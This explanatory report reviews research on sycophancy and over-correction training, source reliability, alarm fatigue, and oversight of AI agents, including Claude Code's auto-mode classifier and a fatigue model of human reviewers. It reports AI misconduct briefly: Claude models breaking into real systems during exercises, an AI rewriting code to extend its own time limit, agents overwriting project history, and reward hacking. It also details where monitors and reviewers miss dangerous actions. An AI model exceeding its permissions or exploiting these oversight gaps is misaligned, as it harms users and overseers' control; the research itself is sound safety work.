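Training the 8B model only to resist doubled the share of right answers it kept but cut the share of wrong answers it corrected by two thirds. With balanced training, it kept even more right answers and corrected about as many wrong ones as it had before either kind of training. Mistral-7B kept fewer right answers after balanced training than after training only to resist (53% against 65%), but it corrected far more wrong ones and did better overall.

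The resist-only 70B model did badly in both directions, and its results varied widely between runs. In another test, which asked "Are you sure?" after each answer, models from some of these runs no longer answered questions at all. The original 70B model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40% in that test. The resist-only model started at only 44% and fell by 0.4 points, while the balanced model stayed at 73%.

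These experiments compared training on one kind of example with training on an even mix of both, so they do not show how uneven a mix can be before a model learns to refuse corrections regardless of merit. Some developers use uneven mixes. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which tests sycophancy in models that process audio, built a training set with 3,750 examples aimed at resisting misleading feedback and 1,250 aimed at the opposite behaviour. A model that always refused would be right on 75% of these examples. If every example counts equally, a model that judges each correction must therefore be right more than 75% of the time to do better.

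Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict with 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities is sensible for trivia questions, where a model often recognises the right answer once it sees it. But it could fail when a correction seems implausible to the model, such as a test result that contradicts its understanding of the code. In that case, the model also needs to consider how reliable the source is, which this training did not teach.

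### Rewarding useful reasoning

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, measured how often models accept valid corrections after being fine-tuned to disagree with mistaken users, a standard remedy for sycophancy. To 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly, they added a tentative correction from the user, "I think the answer is", followed by the right answer and "I am not sure". The fine-tuned models accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections, depending on the model.

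The researchers do not report how many corrections the original models accepted when they answered directly. The closest comparison is with the original models when told to think step by step, which accepted 61% to 75%. Fine-tuning therefore probably caused much of the refusal, though thinking step by step may have made the models more willing to accept corrections.

Their own method, SMART, rewards a model for reasoning that brings it closer to the right answer. First, a search program explores many lines of reasoning for each training question, trying more alternatives at points where the model is uncertain. Each reasoning step earns a progress reward:

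progress = uncertainty about the answer before the step − uncertainty after it

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty and is highest when all answers seem equally likely. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If a step moves it to 90% and 10%, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so the step earns a reward of 0.53. Uncertainty also falls when a model becomes sure of a wrong answer, so training still needs a separate reward for a correct final answer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the model on the sum of both rewards.

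The table shows results for two of the three models. "Right despite the user" means the model answered correctly even though the user's question contained a false claim. Without the false claim, the original Mistral model answered 48.4% of questions correctly, and the original Qwen model answered 56.7% correctly.

| Method | Mistral-7B: right despite the user | Mistral-7B: valid corrections accepted | Qwen2.5-7B: right despite the user | Qwen2.5-7B: valid corrections accepted |
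|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to think step by step | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, final answer only | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Thinking step by step led the models to accept most corrections, but also most false claims. Only SMART did well at both accepting corrections and rejecting false claims. Its advantage came partly from reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained models to imitate the same reasoning without reinforcement learning, Mistral answered correctly despite the user's false claim only 28.5% of the time, and Qwen only 32.8%.

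SMART's success is surprising given the 1,000-challenge example, because the user is wrong in both kinds of training case that Beigi and colleagues describe. A model that refused every correction would therefore have earned the full reward for its final answers. The progress reward may explain why SMART did not produce such a model, since a reflexive refusal does nothing to reduce uncertainty. Nobody has tested this explanation, for example by training one version with valid corrections and one without. SMART also needs access to the model's internal probabilities, and it worked less well when the challenge was reworded. LLaMA2's accuracy under pressure was 51.6% with the usual wording and 38.9% with a different sentence.

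### Discounting a whole source

Training can also change how much a model later learns from a particular source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using facts about famous people. They replaced the people's names with meaningless aliases and wrote statements that linked each alias to a name. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for the source of the statement.

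In the first stage, they fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on these statements and on questions and answers about the aliases. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, so if the statement said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Statements with the other tag always contradicted the answers. The tags were random strings, so the model could learn their reliability only from this pattern.

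In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions or answers. All these statements were true, whichever tag they had. The model still answered later questions about an alias better when its statement had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions. Training had changed how much the model learned from each source, an effect the researchers call *implicit meta-learning*.

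They also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model did not distinguish between them. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model relied more on the tag than on whether each statement fitted the answers. It absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more than true statements with the unreliable one. This resembles channel-wide neglect, since the unreliable tag's few true statements lost influence because most statements with that tag were false.

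The researchers gave some second-stage statements a tag that the model had never seen. For reasons that remain unexplained, the model did better on these statements than on those with the reliable tag when asked directly for the name behind an alias. If the model had simply learned to trust the reliable tag, it should not have done better with an unknown one. The model did do better with the reliable tag when the researchers combined the two stages. It is too early to conclude that giving a discredited source a new name restores trust in it.

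The mechanism is also uncertain. The model may have learned to store or retrieve statements differently depending on the tag. Or it may have learned that the bad tag means something like "is not", in which case it would be reading statements with that tag correctly when it discounts them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the result as the model inferring reliability by finding the explanation that best fits facts scattered across its training data.

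The experiment tested what a model learns from training documents, so it does not show that the model would reject a correction from the same source in a conversation. When the researchers put the statements in the prompt instead, the model used them but did not develop this lasting difference. The result matters most to developers who train on text marked with its origin, such as a forum's name or a label for user feedback. If most of the text with a given mark is wrong, the model may learn less from the accurate text with that mark.

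### Stating how reliable a source is

Signs of reliability can also help a model avoid refusing every challenge. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 challenges come from a testing tool and 80 of these are valid, while the other 900 come from users and only 20 are valid. A model that accepts everything from the tool and refuses everything from users scores 80 + 880 = 960. This beats both refusing everything and judging each challenge with 80% accuracy. But the model still refuses the users' 20 valid corrections, so it should also learn to judge the content of each challenge.

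Current models do not use such information well without training. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that how far models revised their answers had almost no correlation with a source's reliability (0.03) and only a slightly higher one with its popularity (0.07). This is partly because models misjudge which sources are reliable. When they had to rate each source first, their revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with actual reliability. Even 0.46 suggests that they made limited use of their ratings. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at taking reliability into account.

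Stating a source's reliability as a number helps some models more than others. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma followed a wrong hint 1.3% of the time when the prompt said the source was right 20% of the time, and 58.6% of the time when the prompt said 90%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.4 responded little to the number. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen models moved towards a source's answer even when the prompt said the source was right 0% of the time. A source that is always wrong rules out the answer it gives, so the models should have moved away from that answer. A source with a stated reliability of 1% also influenced them more than one with 5%.

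A developer who wants a model to use reliability labels should train it on sources of varying reliability, with labels that match how often each source is right. The examples should include valid corrections from poor sources and wrong ones from good sources, or the model can earn full reward by using only the label.

The label must also be hard to fake, since most models that Shapira and colleagues tested gave a user's report of a tool result nearly as much weight as an actual tool result. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of training with written feedback, call for ways to verify where feedback comes from before a model trusts it. They also warn that models trained on a first answer, a written critique and an improved answer may learn to follow any critique, even a wrong one, which is the opposite of over-correction.

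### What consistency training may suppress

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it to make models ignore users' mistaken preferences. They recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then added a sentence in which the user favoured a wrong option and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. Another version trained the model to keep its internal activity the same for both prompts. Both versions reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models without an obvious loss of general knowledge.

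The risk of over-correction is greater with consistency training than with an uneven mix of examples, because consistency training directly rewards a model for not letting the user's message change its answer. Adding valid corrections would make this worse, because the model would learn to keep its wrong answer when the user had supplied the right one. Even in the published version, the training target is the model's first answer, whether or not that answer is right.

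Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test could not detect this because it used only wrong suggestions from users. They also trained Gemini to refuse harmful requests even when users disguised them, for example as role play. Training on the model's outputs cut the success rate of one set of such attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but also made the model refuse substantially more harmless requests that looked suspicious. This gives some reason for concern, though the researchers expect that adding examples of such harmless requests would fix it.

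A developer could protect valid corrections in a similar way, by using consistency training only for details that should never affect an answer, such as flattery or a preference without a reason. Separate examples, with the correct answer as the target, could then teach the model to change its answer when the user provides evidence.

Consistency training can also reinforce an existing fault. Africa and Mani applied seven consistency methods to models they deliberately trained to misbehave. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs made the sycophantic models less sycophantic, and most of the rest made them worse. The same methods usually reduced another fault, exploiting loopholes in a task to earn reward. The researchers suggest that consistency training strengthens stable habits and weakens unstable ones. They prove that when a method generates several answers and trains on the highest-scoring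 one, a fault becomes more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to contain it.

These results seem to conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues, whose methods were among the seven. This may be because the models in the later study had already learned to agree with users. Nobody seems to have tested models that stubbornly refuse corrections. If stubbornness is a stable habit, consistency training could reinforce it too, so a developer should measure how a model responds to valid corrections before using the method.

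### Leaving out unclear feedback

Developers can also train models on users' reactions to the models' work, but these reactions are often ambiguous. A customer who says "thank you so much for trying" may be politely giving up. Training on every reaction would teach the model from failures, but discarding all reactions would lose what users know. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested a compromise, a filter that learns only from clear reactions and abstains on the rest.

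Small models with 0.6 billion parameters worked as shopping assistants for simulated customers. Each night, they were trained on the day's attempts that a filter had accepted. An early version of the filter judged attempts only by how satisfied the customer seemed, so it accepted failed attempts that ended in polite farewells. After training on one to three such failures on the first night, three of five models mostly stopped completing purchases.

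A later version of the filter first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result, and classified the verdict as good or bad only if they had. On the same recorded reactions, it wrongly counted 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as successes, down from 15.8%. It also identified fewer genuine acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

| Source of lessons | Shopping score at two weeks | Shopping score at 60 days | Lessons per day |
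|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome of each attempt | about 63 | about 62 | 20–21 |
| Clear customer reactions, four of five models | 53–60 | 9–22 | about 2 |

The models started at about 13 out of 100. For two weeks, four of the five that learned from clear reactions nearly matched those that learned from true outcomes, but then they lost most of their gains. The fifth collapsed after learning from one polite farewell. The four kept declining even though only 2% to 10% of their lessons came from failures. The filter may have let through too few lessons, but Kongsilp did not test this by limiting the true-outcome models to two lessons a day. In an earlier experiment, models with even fewer lessons held their gains for two weeks.

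A filter also cannot recover information that the user never had. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see the database that the agent was supposed to change, and they sincerely thanked it after failures. The filter classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the resulting lessons came from failed attempts. After a month of learning from these lessons, a larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Learning from true outcomes also lowered its rate, to 13%, possibly because most of those lessons came from one type of task. Developers should therefore train a model on a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and use verified outcomes elsewhere.

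Filtering can also upset the balance between valid and wrong corrections. Suppose a developer starts with 500 of each and keeps only those that an automated checker can confirm as valid or wrong. If it can do this for 80% of the wrong corrections but only 20% of the valid ones, 400 wrong and 100 valid remain. A model that judges corrections with 80% accuracy then earns no more reward than one that refuses them all. The developer should count both kinds again after filtering and restore the balance, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did.

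### When a poor source improves

Developers will want to know whether a model that has learned to discount a source can learn to heed it again once the source improves. No experiment found so far makes a source of corrections unreliable during training, then restores it and measures how quickly the model heeds it again. The closest is the second stage of the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which the formerly unreliable tag appeared only on true statements and the model still learned less from them. But that stage contained no questions and answers, so the model had no evidence that the source had improved.

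Keeping information about sources' reliability in the prompt may avoid the problem. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) give a model the record of its past interactions with other AI agents. The model uses the record to build a profile of each agent before deciding whom to trust, and reinforcement learning improves its use of the profiles. A model with 4 billion parameters did better with this method than one about eight times its size that did not see the record. If a source improves, an operator can update the record without retraining the model. This will not help if the model's weights already make it discount the source regardless of the record.

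An experiment could directly measure how quickly a model starts accepting corrections from a source that has become reliable. A developer would train a model on corrections from two tools, A and B. Tool A would be right 10% of the time in the first phase and 90% in the second, while tool B would be right 90% of the time throughout. A control model would get the same training, but with both tools right 90% of the time in both phases. During the second phase, the developer would regularly test both models in new conversations with valid and wrong corrections from each tool. If the first model took longer than the control to accept valid corrections from A, then A's earlier errors would have had a lasting effect. If it also accepted fewer valid corrections from B than the control did, the effect would have spread to a tool that had been reliable throughout.

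The developer should run the experiment with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the training examples show the model how to accept a correction even if it would never do so by itself. In reinforcement learning, the model has to accept a correction before that behavior can be rewarded, so recovery could take much longer.

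## Cutting false alarms and rationing human review

An operator who finds that people are ignoring a channel can try to send them less noise, but every way of doing this risks removing a signal that mattered. Most trials report only how many alarms a measure removed, not whether people responded better to the remaining alarms or whether anyone was harmed because an alarm had been removed.

### Removing signals nobody acts on

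The simplest way to cut false alarms is to stop monitoring cases where the signals almost never change what anyone does. *Indication-specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites a study of low-risk patients in hospital with chest pain. Heart monitoring produced an average of 4.7 alarms an hour but changed the treatment of only 0.2% of the patients. Ending it would remove all of these alarms, but about two patients in every 1,000 would lose whatever benefit it gave them. We can't tell from the percentage whether those two needed a small change of medicine or would have died without the monitoring.

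Google applies a similar idea to *static analysis*, in which software searches code for likely mistakes without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) describes how early attempts failed. During a week-long campaign in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from the tool FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%, and many of the faults they left unfixed were real but unimportant. When Google later posted the warnings as comments in code review, developers lost confidence in the tool because too many comments led to no action.

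Google now calls a warning an *effective false positive* if developers take no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning is correct. The limit depends on where the warning appears:

- A check that stops code from compiling must produce no effective false positives. Google fixes every existing instance of the fault before it turns the check on.
- A check that comments during code review may produce up to 10%. Each comment has a "Please fix" and a "Not useful" button. If "Not useful" clicks pass the 10% limit, Google disables the check until its author improves it.

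Google has dropped ordinary compiler warnings because its developers ignored them. In January 2018, people clicked "Please fix" on comments from its automated checks more than 5,000 times a day, and "Not useful" about 250 times. These figures leave out anyone who ignored a comment without clicking either button, so a check that people neglect could still seem useful.

Sadowski and colleagues do not report how many faults went undetected while a check was off. The rule also relies on developers' judgement, which can be wrong. About once a week, someone complained that one check had miscounted the arguments to a function. The check was right every time, and the complaints stopped when Google rewrote its message to explain the fault. If enough people had clicked "Not useful", Google would have withdrawn an accurate check because its message was poorly worded.

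The 10% limit suits faults that do little harm if missed, because later tests may catch them. It would be a poor rule for a monitor that checks whether AI agents have deleted databases. A type of warning that is false 95% of the time can be well worth keeping if a true one prevents a large loss.

### Changing thresholds and adding delays

Brief dips that end on their own set off many hospital alarms. A hospital can avoid some of these alarms by setting a more extreme limit or making the monitor wait several seconds before it sounds. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients to calculate how often a low-oxygen alarm would sound at different settings. The table shows the results in alarms per patient per day.

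| Alarm limit (oxygen saturation) | 20-second delay | 30-second delay | 40-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 28.8 | 22.8 | 17.5 |
| 87% | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| 85% | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

Small changes to alarm settings can greatly reduce the number of alarms. In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, lowering the limit from 90% to 88% and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds would have cut alarms by 62%. That figure was calculated from old recordings, and it doesn't show how many of the removed alarms were for patients who needed help.

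Van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring*, did count missed cases. They studied 39 surgical patients who wore wireless sensors and had 18 complications during monitoring, such as pneumonia. The existing alarms gave a relevant signal for 11 of the 18, in seven cases before staff had confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers then simulated six changes:

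- Three of them cut the number of alarms but missed more complications. These were higher upper limits in the first days after surgery, higher upper limits during the day, and a longer delay.
- Two caught more complications but multiplied the alarms. One fitted the limits to each patient, and the other looked for trends over several hours.
- Only one, relaxing the lower limits at night, cut alarms without missing any more complications. None of the useful alarms in the study had come from a low reading, so there was nothing to lose.

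With so few complications, each counts for nearly six percentage points. A larger study might find that the night-time change has a cost too.

Few trials measure how staff respond after the alarms have changed. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021) watched 60 nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before training and 100 hours after. The nurses learned to prepare the skin under electrodes, replace the electrodes daily and adjust alarm limits. False alarms fell from 552 to 255. The share of alarms that got an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, and the share that got no response from anyone fell from 43% to 34%.

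The share of alarms that got an effective response rose only because there were fewer alarms, since the number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245. True alarms nearly doubled, from 142 to 267, and nobody explained why. The patients may have been sicker, or the new limits may have caught more. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, with 33 breathing-rate alarms after the training in one table and 69 in others. The study had no comparison group and did not measure harm to patients.

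*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* compared nurses who had a reminder tool with nurses who did not. Those with the tool adjusted alarm limits and cancelled unnecessary alarms more often. They also responded faster than they had before they used it.

Harm is harder to study, but *Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure lead to less perioperative hypotension?* measured low blood pressure, which is close to it. An anaesthesia department had made its low-blood-pressure alarms more sensitive, the opposite of the usual change. Across 4,222 patients, the average share of low readings did not change. Patients were 16% less likely ever to fall below a mean pressure of 65 mmHg, but in procedures where low pressure was common, they had more of it than before. The researchers suggest that anaesthetists may have switched off an alarm that now sounded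 too often. If so, the extra alarms did harm where they were frequent, although they helped where they were rare. This is a guess, because the records do not show who switched off which alarms.

Other evidence gives little reason to expect new settings to be enough. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, changed the default alarm settings and trained staff in one intensive care unit, and concluded that the two together did not improve alarm fatigue enough. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications and found little direct evidence about how well staff monitored patients afterwards or whether improvements lasted.

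### Merging duplicates

A few sources often produce most of the noise. In the intensive care recordings above, 10% of patients accounted for more than half of the oxygen alarms. In a large teaching hospital, one pair of blood-thinning drugs caused 49.8% of the most serious drug-interaction alerts, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. An operator who groups similar signals can deal with such a source once instead of thousands of times.

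*Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a system that filters out false security alerts. It groups alerts by the similarity of their command lines, the text instructions that start programs. It removed 82% of false alerts and misclassified at most 0.1% of malicious ones, so the share of real threats among the remaining alerts was about six times higher. That share may still be small. If one alert in 10,000 is malicious before filtering, about one in 1,700 is malicious afterward.

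Merging alerts can also hide how many there were. In the largest attack at the Illinois supercomputing centre, the clearest sign of trouble was the flood of alerts from one server. Merging them into a single line would have hidden that sign, unless the line also showed the count and how fast it was rising.

### Ranking by severity

Ranking keeps every signal but makes the serious ones stand out. The best-known evidence comes from Paterno and colleagues (2009), who compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports that doctors in that study accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital that sorted its alerts into tiers, and 34% at the one that did not.

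A rate of exactly 100% suggests that the system did not let doctors override these warnings. If so, the comparison shows that a block works, not that doctors pay more attention to a well-sorted list. The two hospitals may also differ in many other ways, and acceptance does not measure harm to patients.

A "severe" label does little if most of the alerts that carry it are unhelpful. At the teaching hospital just mentioned, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts in the "very severe" tier. Pharmacists who reviewed some of these overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, so most of the overrides were probably justified. The alerts didn't take into account details such as a patient's heart tracing, and they also fired when the two drugs were given too far apart to matter.

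In the strongest trial, nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to a system that ranked drug-interaction alerts and showed only those that mattered most in intensive care. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, the number of high-risk drug combinations given fell by 12–14% across 9,887 patients. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations.

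This trial measured what staff did and how patients fared, and the random order makes other explanations less likely. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. The other four went from no alerts to a few good ones, so the result does not isolate the benefit of removing unhelpful alerts. The main outcome also leaves out any harm from the lower-risk combinations that no longer set off an alert.

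### Screening automatically

Software can also investigate each signal and pass on only those that look real. Several research teams have built AI systems that do this for security alerts:

| System | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts passed on | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORTEX | Not in its results table | 14.2%, down from 24.9% with a single agent | 152 seconds, up from 45 |
| SIR agent | 14 of 475 (2.9%) | 85 of 319 (26.6%) | Not given |
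| AIDA | 7 of 225 (3.1%) | 12 of 1,022 (1.2%) | 13 seconds |

The first row comes from Wei and colleagues. Their omission matters because a system can cut false alarms by dismissing more alerts, including real ones. The second row comes from *SIR-Bench* (2026), which cites operational data suggesting that experienced analysts catch 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alerts. By that comparison, the agent catches more attacks and rejects about as many false alerts.

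*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes AIDA. The best of five earlier approaches missed 40.4% of the attacks in the same set of alerts. AIDA caught nearly all attacks of the two most common types but missed all three examples of another type, so its average detection rate may not hold for rare kinds of attack. Each alert cost about $0.11 to investigate.

The paper also reports that 99.3% of the alerts AIDA dismissed were harmless. This figure depends heavily on the share of alerts that are real attacks, which was 18% in the test. In a channel where one alert in 1,000 is an attack, software that dismissed everything would be right 99.9% of the time. With the same error rates in that channel, AIDA would pass analysts about 97 real attacks and 1,170 false alerts from every 100,000 alerts. Analysts would have far fewer alerts to review, but more than nine in ten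 of them would still be false.

#### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, the automated check that replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts, screens actions before they happen. Anthropic describes the steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that a user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit any code, such as one that allows every Python command.
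2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because the user can review them later.
3. A classifier takes everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the same model looks again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot get an action approved by arguing for it.

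The fourth step reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Adding the second look to the quick answer cut the share of harmless actions that the classifier wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overstepping actions that it missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

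After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Mistaken blocks probably cluster, because an agent may need the same harmless permission repeatedly. If they were independent, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty, so a return to manual approval would usually mean that something was wrong.

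In the planted-command experiment, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. For commands like these, adding a human prompt to auto mode would have interrupted people for almost no gain, though more attentive reviewers might have caught more.

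Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 6.3% of those with manual approval. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The comparison has several limits:

- Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill, in the type of work or in how much they let the agent do.
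- The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm.
- The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that safety systems flag 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions. Then 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto-mode sessions per 100,000 contain serious harm, and auto mode is slightly worse.

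The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but cannot prove it. Anthropic also sells the product, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

#### Scanning 481 million transcripts

Screening can also let people search more records than they could read. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken one person more than 400 working years at five minutes per transcript.

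The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This was a small test of the method, and even with all four found, the true detection rate could be as low as 47%. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model turned out to have internet access, so even a perfect reviewer would not have seen the incident.

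### Escalating the rest

Once software has screened a channel, the operator has to decide how many of the remaining cases to send to a person. If reviewers never tired, sending more would always catch more. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who does tire. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

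reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything up to the 25th review. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and ten of them, spread evenly, are dangerous. If a reviewer sees all 100, their average reliability is about 56%, and they catch between five and six of the dangerous actions. If a guard, the software that decides what to escalate, sends the reviewer only 40 actions, including nine of the dangerous ones, their average reliability is 94%, and they catch eight or nine.

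Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, with a language model as the guard. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got past both the guard and the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
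| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything lets more dangerous actions through in every row, because the extra actions are mostly safe and push the dangerous ones later in the queue. The benefit of escalating selectively depends on a guard that can tell safe actions from dangerous ones. If the guard chose at random, escalating everything would be best in this model, since even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions and nobody catches those that skip review.

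Turan assumed the shape and numbers of the fatigue curve without measuring any reviewers, and describes the result as a consequence of the model, not a finding about people. The 17% and 5% refusal rates in the planted-command experiment suggest a different curve, which starts very low and falls further. Sending fewer cases to reviewers who followed that curve would help, but they would still miss most of the dangerous ones.

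The best shares in the table would not carry over to ordinary use either. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and one person labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous. Where only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a guard that escalated 64% of all actions would overwhelm its reviewer. An operator could use the same method with a realistic base rate and a reliability curve measured with planted signals.

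### The dispute over human approval

Some companies have concluded that people should stop approving agents' actions one by one. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that people asked to approve actions repeatedly start well but that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He compares them to a nurse who answers every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, misses a real emergency.

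The evidence supports Brandwine's conclusion about approval prompts better than it supports the explanation for it. Testers in the planted-command experiment got worse, but they did poorly even early on, when they refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. The explanation doesn't fully fit hospital nurses either, since those in the larger Philadelphia film study still responded quickly to alarms that needed action.

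Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, logs record whom it acted for, and the person who deployed it answers for what it does. Amazon also bans some destructive actions outright, caps each agent's privileges and narrows them further for each task. These bans and caps work even when nobody is paying attention, while accountability helps only after something has gone wrong, unless it makes people more careful about what they deploy. Brandwine says that telling an agent why an action is forbidden gives "dramatically better results" than just forbidding it, but the article contains no figures for this or the other measures.

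Mitchell and colleagues accept that current oversight works badly, but they conclude that developers should support overseers instead of working around them. They want agents to pause at important points, and employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and help them keep up their skills. They fear a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails.

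Skill matters, since advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. The evidence that overseeing agents erodes skill is weaker. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other kinds of automation or tasks such as essay writing. Keeping permission prompts would probably not prevent any loss of skill, because someone who approves 97% of them, often without reading, gets little practice at judging code. Writing and debugging some code without an agent would be better practice.

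In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. Otherwise, the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures that others caused. This is also a problem for Amazon's approach, which would hold whoever deployed an agent responsible even for failures they could not have foreseen.

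In one of their examples, an AI system for running experiments reached a time limit that its users had set and tried to rewrite the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiment faster. A permission prompt would have shown an ordinary file edit, and auto mode lets edits inside a project through without consulting the classifier. Somebody still has to review the work as a whole, because checks on single actions can miss changes like this.

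Passi and Singh's account, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, explains why oversight is difficult. They did not test whether their recommendations, such as better records of an agent's work and more time for reviewers, would help people catch more failures. In Yan's experiment, people who read plain-language descriptions of actions blocked more than half of the overreach, which is somewhat encouraging, though the task was short.

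The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since neither defends a bare approval prompt for every command, and Amazon's approach still leaves people to set the limits. When software takes over approval, someone also has to check the software. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, include human oversight among their ten principles for managing agents and call for research on how to verify oversight that developers delegate to AI.

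Whether well-supported reviewers would add much to a good classifier is still disputed. Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle this, because it compared the company's classifier with people who had bare prompts and little at stake. A better trial would plant the same dangerous actions under four conditions: reviewers with bare prompts, reviewers with plain-language explanations and regular breaks, a classifier alone, and a classifier that sends uncertain cases to supported reviewers. Repeating the trial after six months, with the classifier switched off for a day, would also show whether people who had relied on it had lost the skill to review actions without it.

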